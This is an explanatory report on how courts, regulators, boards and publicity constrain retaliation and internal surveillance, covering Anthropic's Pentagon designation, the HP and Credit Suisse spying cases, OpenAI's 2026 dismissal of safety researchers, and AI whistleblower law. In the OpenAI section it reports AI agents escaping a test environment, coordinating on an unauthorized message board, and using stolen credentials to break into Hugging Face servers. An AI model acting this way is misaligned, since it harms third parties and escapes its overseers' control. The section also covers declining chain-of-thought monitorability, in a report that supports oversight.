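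Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban, the boycott by contractors and the designation under the narrower law, but the designation under the broader law still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

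### How a label on a company differs from a clearance decision

Both decisions depend on predicting whether someone the government trusts will betray that trust. The government had already made one such prediction about Anthropic when the Pentagon's security agency, after 18 months of vetting, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. The clearance let Anthropic support classified projects while both restrictions were in force.

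Nobody has a right to a clearance, but a company has a right to be considered for government contracts on the same terms as others. When the government takes away that right and also damages the company's reputation, courts treat the combination as a loss of liberty, and the government must normally give the company notice and a chance to reply. Under Eisenhower's 1960 order, a contractor's employee who loses access has not been found disloyal. The narrower supply chain law has no similar provision, so a designation under it marks a company as a possible saboteur.

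A supply chain designation also affects more people than a revoked clearance, which only keeps one person away from secrets. The designation requires other companies to remove a product from their military work. Hegseth's announcement went further and would have cut Anthropic off from any contractor's civilian business, though his lawyers conceded that he had no authority to order that.

Neither the D.C. Circuit's reading of the broader law nor CISA's definition of an insider threat makes an exception for acts of conscience. If motive is irrelevant, a supplier that openly refuses to let the military use its product for something dangerous poses the same kind of risk as one that plants a hidden fault.

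### The case for presidential discretion

Classified information belongs to the government, and voters choose the president to look after it. The D.C. Circuit's argument in Dorothy Bailey's case, that proving distrust in court can expose secrets, applies here too. Wrongly granting access can also get people killed, which is worse than the harm to one person from wrongly refusing it. In Anthropic's case, the government's lawyers argued that deference to a secretary's judgment is "at its apex" when the judgment is a prediction about national security, Law & Crime reported.

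Former officials have an especially weak claim to access because their clearances exist for the government's convenience. A president who never intends to consult them gains little by renewing their clearances. Biden also restricted access out of distrust in 2021, when he cited Trump's "erratic behavior" in denying him the intelligence briefings customarily given to former presidents.

This is a good argument for letting presidents choose whom they confide in, and it may well justify the revocations for Brennan and the letter's signers. It is much weaker when applied to the clearances of Krebs's colleagues, whom nobody had accused of anything. It does not support ordering contractors to report which law firm they use, because a president can protect secrets without controlling whom private companies hire.

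### Which checks worked

Courts did the most to protect the targets, and they acted far faster for those who sued than they had in the 1950s. William Greene waited more than six years for a ruling on his clearance, while the law firms had partial protection within a week and Anthropic had an injunction in 27 days. Retaliation was usually the winning argument. Due process arguments also helped, but the D.C. Circuit showed in Anthropic's case how easily a court can call the lack of a prior hearing harmless if the target could object afterwards.

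Trump and his officials made retaliation unusually easy to prove by stating their motives publicly. Lin quoted Trump's and Hegseth's posts at length, and Trump wrote his complaints about the law firms into the orders. A more careful official could revoke the same clearances one at a time, give a routine reason for each and say nothing in public. Judges would then have much less evidence of retaliation, and *Egan* would discourage them from looking for more.

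Public protest alone did not persuade Trump to withdraw his measures against Brennan or Perkins Coie. Scores of former officials objected to Brennan's treatment, and more than 500 law firms signed a brief for Perkins Coie, though few of the largest joined. Public support may still have made it easier for the targets to hold out. Employees of OpenAI and Google, for example, filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

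The courts had cases to decide because some firms refused to settle. All four firms that sued won in the trial courts, but each first had to risk losing clients. Paul Weiss, Krebs and the agencies that dropped Claude acted before any judge had ruled on the order affecting them. For Krebs and the firms that settled, the threat achieved much of its purpose whether or not it was lawful.

The First Amendment argument that won most of these cases would not protect employees of a private AI lab from their employer, because the amendment restrains only the government. Employees whom the lab punished for speaking out would have to rely on other laws, their contracts, or their ability to embarrass the lab publicly.

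## Corporate leak hunts at Hewlett-Packard and Credit Suisse

Hewlett-Packard (HP), the American computer maker, and the Swiss bank Credit Suisse both spied on their own senior people. In 2005 and 2006, HP's investigators obtained the private phone records of directors and journalists to find out who was leaking boardroom discussions. Credit Suisse had detectives follow executives and others between 2016 and 2019. At both companies, those responsible for the spying were also senior, and the facts were published only because of outsiders.

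### The leaks from HP's board

Early in 2005, outside lawyers interviewed HP's directors about leaks to the press and asked each of them to reaffirm their duty of confidentiality. The interviews did not identify the source, and the leaks continued, according to Hewlett-Packard's *Form 8-K* (2006).

Patricia Dunn, who became the board's nonexecutive chair that year, started an investigation at other directors' request. HP's acting chief executive referred her to the head of global security, who referred her to Ron DeLia, a private investigator. DeLia's first attempt, from April to August 2005, failed. After a new leak in January 2006, Dunn and the new chief executive, Mark Hurd, agreed to try again. Dunn later testified that she had suggested hiring an outside firm, but HP's general counsel, Ann Baskins, chose Kevin Hunsaker, a lawyer on her staff who handled ethics investigations. Hunsaker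 kept DeLia.

HP had good reason to look for the leaker. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), the record of a congressional hearing, Dunn testified that leaks give some investors an unfair advantage and that the January leak may have moved another company's share price by as much as 8%. HP's outside lawyer, Larry Sonsini, argued that directors cannot supervise management properly if their most sensitive discussions leak. There is no sign that the leaker was exposing wrongdoing. Each suspect was also more likely to be the leaker than in most insider investigations, because only a few people knew what the board had discussed.

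### How investigators got the phone records

The investigators relied on "pretexting", which means pretending to be someone else to get that person's records. HP's side supplied names and Social Security numbers to Action Research Group, a small Florida company, which passed them to freelance contractors. A contractor called the phone company or went to its website, posed as the customer, and gave all or part of the Social Security number as proof. The records went back through Action Research to HP's team, which searched them for calls to reporters. According to the US Department of Justice's *Owner, Employee And Contractor Of Private Investigative Firm Sentenced* (2012), Action Research conspired to get the records of at least 14 people this way for HP, and of 19 others for other clients.

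According to one member of Congress, the investigation covered at least seven directors, nine journalists, two employees and some of their relatives. Dunn said the investigators had taken her records too, which makes it less likely that she was using the inquiry to pursue personal grudges. The investigators also followed people, posed as a disgruntled employee to send a reporter an email with hidden tracking software, and discussed planting spies in newsrooms.

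The second investigation did find the leaker. George Keyworth, a long-standing director, admitted at a board meeting on May 18, 2006, that he had disclosed confidential information. He reportedly asked why nobody had asked him. This complaint is not very convincing, since HP's lawyers had questioned the directors a year earlier.

### The lawyers' assurances and the staff who objected

HP's security staff objected to the method while the second investigation was still under way. In February 2006 Vince Nye wrote to his manager, Anthony Gentilucci, that it was "unethical at the least, and probably illegal" and asked him to stop using it immediately. A co-worker and Fred Adler, a former law enforcement officer, also complained to their managers. Lawyers assured them that at least two attorneys had reviewed everything and found it legal.

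These complaints failed because HP's legal department was judging an investigation that it was running itself. Hunsaker had also asked about the method. Gentilucci told him that investigators called phone operators "under some ruse", which Gentilucci considered "on the edge but above board", and Hunsaker replied, "I shouldn't have asked."

HP had little legal advice to support the investigators' methods. Representative Ed Whitfield, who chaired the hearing, said the only formal opinion his staff had found came from DeLia's lawyer, and that a law clerk had written it. Dunn said there was another memo, which HP had not produced. When a former director questioned the methods in June 2006, Sonsini consulted Baskins and Hunsaker and passed on their assurance that they had been "within legal limits". They were all relying on other people's assurances, many of which traced back to the investigators.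 Sonsini's firm did not look into the matter properly until later that summer, and it then told the board that it could not confirm the methods were legal. California law already prohibited using false pretenses to get customer records from a public utility, a category that includes phone companies there.

It is still unclear how much Dunn knew. She testified that she had believed the records came from public sources and had not understood what pretexting involved until mid-2006. DeLia said he had no doubt he had discussed impersonation with her.

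### Tom Perkins and the missing explanation

Tom Perkins, a venture capitalist who chaired the board's nominating and governance committee, resigned during the meeting at which Keyworth confessed. He believed Dunn had agreed to deal with the leaker privately, and he objected to naming Keyworth in front of the whole board and asking him to resign over what Perkins thought was a minor offense. Perkins did not yet know about the phone records.

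Listed American companies must report a director's resignation to the SEC. If the director left because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must also describe the disagreement, show the director the description, and publish any letter the director writes in response. HP reported on May 22 that Perkins had left, but gave no reason. Its lawyers had concluded that his disagreement was with Dunn, not the company. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007) found that omitting the reason violated the disclosure rule. HP settled without a fine, according to the Associated Press's *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director's resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007).

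A complete filing in May would have disclosed the leak investigation and the argument over Keyworth to investors, but not the pretexting. The pretexting came out because Perkins kept asking questions after he left. On June 19 he asked HP how it had conducted the investigation, and HP told him that somebody had used pretexting to get phone records. Perkins and the SEC's staff also challenged the May filing. On September 6, about 17 months after DeLia's first investigation began, HP admitted the pretexting in a fuller public account. The disclosure rule helped by giving Perkins a specific violation to complain about and the SEC a reason to write to the company.

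### Who paid for HP's investigation

At the House hearing on September 28, ten witnesses, including Baskins, Hunsaker and DeLia, invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. Baskins resigned that morning, and Dunn had resigned six days earlier. Hurd, who had approved the second investigation, succeeded Dunn as chair.

In December HP agreed to pay $14.5 million to settle civil charges brought by California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer. Most of the money went into a fund for enforcing privacy and intellectual property laws. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that HP also had to appoint an independent director to oversee its compliance with the law and its own ethics rules. The director would report violations to both the attorney general and HP's board. The settlement also gave HP's chief ethics officer more oversight, but this is less reassuring because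 an ethics lawyer had run the leak hunt.

The criminal cases achieved less. Lockyer charged Dunn, Hunsaker, DeLia and an Action Research employee with four felonies each. In March 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against Dunn, who had advanced cancer. The other three pleaded no contest to a single misdemeanor, which the judge was to dismiss after they did community service. Parloff (2007), in *HP charges dismissed*, argued that Lockyer had stretched older laws to cover conduct that no California law specifically banned, and that Dunn had acted in good faith on her lawyers' advice. Lockyer answered that HP's legal research was essentially consulting a lawyer connected to one of the defendants and "surfing the Web". The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's documents largely support his description of the research, but that doesn't settle whether Dunn knew how poor it was.

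In federal court, Action Research's owner and his son received probation. In December 2012, the judge sentenced Bryan Wagner, one of the freelancers who had obtained the records, to three months in prison, almost seven years after he did the work. Wagner received the heaviest known punishment, although he was among the people furthest removed from HP's board.

Congress also outlawed pretexting for phone records, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The House had approved the bill in April 2006, before the scandal broke, according to the legislative history printed with the US Congress' *Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006* (2007). Publicity from the scandal helped revive the bill in the Senate that December.

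This law would barely affect a leak hunt at an AI lab. Adler told Congress that HP's staff sign an agreement giving the company access to their work email, computers and corporate phone records. The investigators had to impersonate people only to get records that HP didn't hold. If employees do nearly all their work on a lab's own systems, the lab can learn a lot about them without deceiving anyone.

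### The surveillance of Iqbal Khan

Iqbal Khan, the former head of wealth management at Credit Suisse, left the bank in July 2019. On August 29 its rival UBS announced that it had hired him. The same day, Credit Suisse's chief operating officer, Pierre-Olivier Bouée, told the bank's head of security to have Khan followed. Private detectives followed him for seven business days, until he spotted them on September 17 (Neghaiwi and Shields, 2019, *Credit Suisse clears CEO Thiam of spying on star banker*). Khan confronted a detective who was following him and his wife through Zurich.

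The bank wanted to know whether Khan was trying to take staff or clients with him, which his contract forbade. This was a reasonable concern about someone joining a competitor, but neither the surveillance nor the later inquiry found any evidence that he had tried.

The board hired a law firm, Homburger, and published the firm's findings on October 1. According to Credit Suisse's *Board of Directors statement on the findings of the investigation* (2019), Bouée took sole responsibility, and the lawyers found no sign that the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam, had known of the operation before it ended. Bouée and the head of security resigned. The bank's chairman, Urs Rohner, apologized to Khan but called it "understandable" that companies hire outsiders to monitor employees, according to Fortune (2019).

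The bank had to correct this account within three months. After press reports of another case, Credit Suisse's *Investigations into new observation allegations* (2019) confirmed that detectives had also followed Peter Goerke, then a member of the executive board, for several days that February. Bouée had ordered this operation too. The people responsible had avoided leaving traces in the bank's systems and had answered untruthfully when the board and Homburger asked about other cases. Homburger, a reputable law firm hired by the board, had missed the case because it relied on insiders' statements and records.

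### What the Swiss regulator found

In December 2019 the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2019), announced that it was appointing an independent auditor to investigate Credit Suisse. FINMA's *Credit Suisse observation activities* (2021) reported that the bank had planned seven surveillance operations between 2016 and 2019 and carried out most of them. The targets were two members of the executive board in Switzerland, along with former employees and third parties abroad.

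FINMA found gaps at almost every stage:

- The bank's policies neither banned surveillance nor regulated it.
- Managers usually made the decisions informally, without giving clear reasons or recording the risks.
- They used outside messaging services, against the bank's own rules, so investigators could not recover all the messages.
- The bank paid through intermediaries or on very rudimentary invoices, and somebody altered one invoice to hide what an operation had cost.

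Several members of the executive board had also known about a plan to watch an employee in Asia in August 2019. This is hard to reconcile with the bank's early account of one executive acting alone. FINMA added that some of Credit Suisse's statements to the public and the regulator had been incomplete or inaccurate.

Credit Suisse replied that most of the other surveillance had been for physical protection, according to finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Rapped in Swiss «Spy» Probe*. This may be true, since banks sometimes need to protect people. But a bank that doesn't write down its reasons at the time will struggle to prove them later, even when they were good.

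FINMA reprimanded two people and opened proceedings against three more, but it could not fine the bank. After UBS took over the failing bank in 2023, FINMA said it had gone to the limits of its legal powers in supervising Credit Suisse, according to Swissinfo. Khan had settled with Credit Suisse in 2021 and withdrawn his criminal complaints, which ended the prosecutors' investigation, according to a Reuters report carried by WHTC.

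FINMA also ordered that the chief executive and the chair approve any future surveillance. This requirement creates a record and makes it harder for them to claim ignorance. It would not have stopped HP's leak investigation, because the chair began it and the chief executive agreed to the second round.

### Which of these checks AI labs face

Khan found out he was being followed because he saw a detective in the street. An employee would see no such sign if a lab searched its own messages for a leaker, as OpenAI's security staff have reportedly done with ChatGPT. Lab employees therefore depend more on formal checks, which apply unevenly.

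The rule on directors' resignations covers Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic, now that it has listed its shares, but not OpenAI while its shares remain unlisted. The rule applies only to directors, so a listed lab need not tell investors why it fired a researcher. Shareholders can sue, as they did at HP in at least five cases, but usually only after learning what happened from someone else.

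No American regulator supervises AI labs as FINMA supervises banks, with the power to send an auditor into the security department. The SEC can investigate a listed lab's disclosures, but in HP's case it ruled on a misleading filing, not the spying. State attorneys general can go further if they suspect a company has broken the law. California's already has a relationship with OpenAI, which negotiated its 2025 restructuring with that office and its Delaware counterpart. But even a strong regulator needs someone to alert it. FINMA uncovered operations going back to 2016 only after Khan's confrontation made the news.

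Directors can raise the alarm about a leak investigation if they know enough about it. Perkins chaired the board's governance committee and knew in general terms that HP was investigating leaks, but nobody had told him about the phone records. He was also wealthy and well connected enough to resign and keep pressing the company. A lab's directors could raise the alarm more easily if they received regular reports on the methods and targets of staff investigations, and if one of them had a duty to report violations to an outside authority, as HP's settlement required for five years. No frontier lab has announced such an arrangement.

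## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

On October 1, 2026, the day after staff found the recording device in an executive conference room, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on AI safety. No public evidence connects the dismissals to the device. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. They say they were doing their jobs and that the company's stated reasons are a pretext. Neither side has published the messages in dispute.

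### The Hugging Face incident and its investigators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, to get information for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, to investigate.

Two METR employees worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research employee who had criticized Anthropic's narrowed security standard, worked with them under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating a hack over several days on an unauthorized message board. The outside investigators published their 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account, according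 to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

According to Redwood Research (2026), the investigation OpenAI had agreed to covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after July 13, but both were out of scope. An employee who discussed such matters with the investigators might have helped them understand the attack while sharing more than OpenAI had agreed to.

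By the end of September, OpenAI also had leaks to worry about. On September 1, The Information published an article about the technique behind the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, and the security concerns it raised. Four weeks later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which two employees had warned top executives about security months before the July incident. Executives had told them testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time.

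### The accusations and the replies

The three former employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, set out their side on October 8 in a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups, and also posted it online.

Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026) reports his account of the dismissal in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him orally that the reason for his dismissal was the way he had communicated with METR, but did not say which communications it meant. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during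 the investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time, which is a weaker claim than that he broke no rule.

Balesni had also worked on the investigation, but the dispute over him seems to center on another project. Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful, as long as the reasoning stays legible and reflects what the model is doing. In 2025 the three had started a paper with researchers from across the industry, which argued that such monitoring was useful but fragile. OpenAI then disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, was "less monitorable", according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026).

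Balesni was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models monitorable, which meant sharing material with people outside OpenAI. He says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any. The letter also says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed, and coordinated the work with senior executives and board members.

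Wang managed programs on the safety team and had previously led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. She says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove her access, but IT didn't, and her mail program mixed the executive's messages with her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message from the executive's inbox, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

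The letter also denies that any of the three was The Information's source, and says the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. The three had also heard rumors about a "shared board-level memo", but OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer.

### What OpenAI says it found

OpenAI's first statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled information "outside established company procedures". On October 9, OpenAI replied to the letter, saying the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI denied that it had ever dismissed anyone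 for raising concerns.

OpenAI told NPR that the three had each broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). If this is true, Wang's account of one accidental click is incomplete. But OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the people who received it or the policies it says the researchers broke. It also has not said who decided to dismiss them.

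On October 22, three weeks after the dismissals, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI had not approved Signal for work but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

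The request to unlock the phones took the investigation well beyond the company's own systems. OpenAI's investigators could ask for access directly, without impersonating people as Hewlett-Packard's had to do to get private phone records. An employee under suspicion might feel unable to refuse, and a personal phone may also hold messages to a lawyer, a doctor or a journalist. It is unclear what limits, if any, OpenAI put on the search.

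METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked. It relies on AI companies for access, so its silence is weak evidence for either side.

### Whether OpenAI was enforcing its rules or removing critics

OpenAI could have had good reasons to act. It had recently suffered a damaging leak, and it relies on employees not to decide for themselves which secrets to share with outsiders. A security team that finds an employee has sent disappearing messages to an outsider cannot tell what they contained, a problem that also hampered the inquiry at Credit Suisse. The researchers do not deny having had extensive contact with outside groups.

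Their opinions were also fairly common at OpenAI. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for it. The letter quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying publicly that monitorability is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". To remove everyone who held such views, the company would have had to dismiss hundreds of people.

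But OpenAI could also have discouraged the rest by removing a few of the most active. The three had worked together on monitorability since before they joined the company, and they wanted AI companies to stop making changes that would reduce it further. OpenAI had just released a less monitorable model, so agreeing to this could have been expensive. The accusations against the three are also quite different, yet all three lost their jobs in the same week. One says she opened a misdirected email, while the other two talked to outsiders.

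OpenAI had invited Greenblatt into its offices to investigate its agents, which makes the researchers' contact with him less suspicious. The invitation alone didn't entitle employees to tell him anything they liked or to use disappearing messages. Whether the chats were a serious breach depends largely on what the researchers discussed and when.

OpenAI did not give the researchers written reasons, which makes its position harder to believe. This does not prove a bad motive, since companies often avoid giving written reasons in case a former employee sues. But it left the three without a specific charge to answer. Even Dorothy Bailey got a written allegation and a hearing in her loyalty case.

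A combination of the two explanations fits the public facts at least as well as either alone. OpenAI may have found real violations and then punished them more severely because the researchers had become a nuisance, much as the AEC did with Oppenheimer's old lie about Chevalier. The following evidence would help to show whether that happened:

| Evidence | Suggests ordinary enforcement if | Suggests removal of critics if | Who could see it |
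|---|---|---|---|
| Dated rules on outside contacts | They were clear before the messages | OpenAI tightened them afterwards | OpenAI |
| Messages to METR and Greenblatt | They held secrets the recipients did not need | They held only what the work required | OpenAI and both ends of each chat, if copies survive |
| Logs of Wang's email access and IT requests | She read many messages or never asked IT to act | They match her account | OpenAI |
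| Earlier breaches by other staff | Those employees also lost their jobs | They got a warning or nothing | OpenAI |
| Records of how the investigation began | It followed a leak or security alert | It followed complaints about the researchers' views | OpenAI |

The fourth row, on how OpenAI treated other staff, would probably be the most informative. It is also the hardest for an outsider to fill in, because employees who were quietly warned have little reason to talk about it.

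OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could ask for all of these records without making any secrets public. The letter's signers had good reason to write to the committee, though it would need its own investigator to avoid relying on the staff who had built the case. If a contract or statute gave the researchers a claim, a judge could also order OpenAI to hand over the records in a lawsuit over the dismissals. The loss of the disappearing messages may hurt the researchers as much as the company, since the researchers could have used them to show that they contained nothing improper.

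### The effect on other employees

Korbak and colleagues write that the dismissals and the rumors that followed have made people they used to work with afraid to speak. Wang warned that anyone still at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

This is plausible, but the public evidence for it comes mostly from the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. Forlini reports continuing controversy among OpenAI's staff, which suggests that at least some were still willing to argue about the dismissals. But employees who talk about a dismissal may hesitate to contact METR.

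The effect may be largest for Korbak's successor, who has to decide every day how much to tell evaluators and knows that the company dismissed Korbak over such decisions. Cautious answers would slow the evaluators down, even if no one had forbidden any disclosure. Clear written rules, which the letter asks for, would help a good deal. Having someone outside the security team who could approve disclosures in advance would also help.

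OpenAI could look for a chilling effect in its own data by comparing how many safety concerns employees raised before and after October, how many they raised anonymously, and how often safety staff contacted outside evaluators. These comparisons would not be conclusive, because the number of real problems also changes. Outsiders have even less evidence. They could see whether a future petition attracts far fewer than 394 OpenAI signatures, but people might decline to sign because they disagreed with it.

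Some signs suggest that OpenAI has not cut itself off from outside researchers. One of its research leaders wrote in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, and in October OpenAI said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. METR published a report that month on weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, although the testing had ended on August 11, well before the dismissals. On November 2 OpenAI announced that it would bring outside researchers into a security project (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026)). The researchers come from Cathedral, the firm that tested Anthropic's suppliers. Hiring a security firm to find technical flaws is useful, but it is different from letting evaluators question how the company makes safety decisions. In September, OpenAI's chief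 executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and the contracts will give more evidence of whether the company meant it.

### The evidence that staff gave the board in 2023

OpenAI's history shows why a lab might need employees who pass on sensitive material. Before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, senior staff secretly gathered evidence about him.

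Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo at the request of the independent directors while he was the company's chief scientist and a board member. The memo accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying and of turning executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

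Sutskever admitted that he had relied heavily on Murati for the memo and had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. The directors also gave Altman no proper chance to answer the evidence, so they made some of the same mistakes as the officials who judged Bailey. These mistakes made their decision harder to defend when most of the staff threatened to leave.

But without material from insiders, the directors would have known much less about the man they were supposed to supervise. Under the controls that labs are building now, an investigator might see an executive collecting screenshots of colleagues' messages and sending them in messages that delete themselves, which looks a lot like leaking. Sutskever had some protection because he was a director writing to other directors. A junior researcher with the same screenshots would have had much less.

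After Altman returned, two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. Sutskever left the company in May 2024 and Murati left that September. Both then founded AI companies, and there is no proof that OpenAI forced either of them out. Even so, an employee deciding whether to take evidence to the board would notice how few of those involved still worked there a year later.

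### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned the board about foreign spies, for allegedly leaking information. His case resembles Balesni's in several ways.

Aschenbrenner worked with the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. According to *OpenAI #8*, a commentary critical of the company, the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with outside researchers about six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) in 2027 or 2028, a timeline he considered already public. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming because he could not remember everyone he had shared the document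 with. Investigators had gone through his communications to build the case.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said sharing such documents for feedback had been normal at OpenAI. He also said the company had already warned him over his security memo to the board, and had told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal. Most of the detail comes from Aschenbrenner, who had an obvious interest in how the events were seen.

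If Aschenbrenner's account is right, it supports the suspicion that OpenAI used a minor breach to get rid of a critic. His dismissal also helps the company a little, because it came two years before Balesni's and was also for sharing a safety document with outsiders. OpenAI can therefore argue that it has enforced a strict rule consistently and that staff knew the risk. That argument would fail if other employees had shared similar documents in the meantime and kept their jobs. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say that many of their colleagues worked with outsiders in much the same way.

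### The exit agreements of 2024

A month after Aschenbrenner left, the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned. For many, that stake was worth more than everything else they owned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign, expecting to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. On May 17, the news site Vox described the agreements. Altman apologized the next day, saying he had not known about the threat to people's equity and that OpenAI had never taken any back.

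On May 22 Vox published company documents containing the threat, including papers that Altman had signed in April 2023. The documents also showed that OpenAI could stop former employees from selling their equity. The next day OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and was releasing them from their promise not to criticize the company, unless the promise was mutual.

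Publicity produced this change in six days, before formal overseers became involved. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, and on July 22 Senator Schatz's office (2024) wrote to Altman to ask about the company's safety and employment practices. That September, Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about advanced AI on its own.

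The publicity was effective partly because every employee might leave one day and had money at stake, so the agreements angered even people who had no wish to criticize OpenAI. The company was also trying to keep and recruit researchers, and Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, had both resigned that week. If OpenAI had never carried out the threat, as Altman said, it lost little by giving it up.

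The documents mattered just as much, because OpenAI could no longer describe the agreements as a misunderstanding once Vox had published the wording and the signatures. In October 2026 the public had a letter from three former employees and a general denial from the company, but no comparable document to settle the dispute. OpenAI promised to keep working with outside evaluators but stood by the dismissals.

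## Whistleblower laws for AI company staff

Most private employees in the United States, including in California, where most American frontier labs have their headquarters, work "at will". Their employer can dismiss them at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The constitutional rights that the law firms used against Trump's orders don't bind private companies, so an engineer fired by a lab needs a contract or statute that prohibited the dismissal in order to challenge it.

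No general federal whistleblower law covers private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the federal law protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger covers only government employees. Protection for private staff mostly depends on the type of wrongdoing. For example, employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, are protected when they report suspected fraud on shareholders. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous often has no covered wrongdoing to report.

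In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use to them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked the labs not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk. They also asked for an anonymous way to reach a lab's board, regulators and an independent expert organization, and for a promise not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. Much of the current demand for AI whistleblower laws goes back to this letter.

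### What California's SB 53 protects

California was the first state to respond with its own law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It mainly requires developers of the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but it also added a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's labor code.

The new chapter protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, points out that a broad reading of this definition could cover everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. Contractors have no protection, although labs often use them for safety testing.

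A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. One is that the developer has broken SB 53's rules on transparency and reporting. The other is that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

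- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

This is a high bar. Even an employee who had predicted the attack on Hugging Face would have needed reason to expect more than $1 billion in damage.

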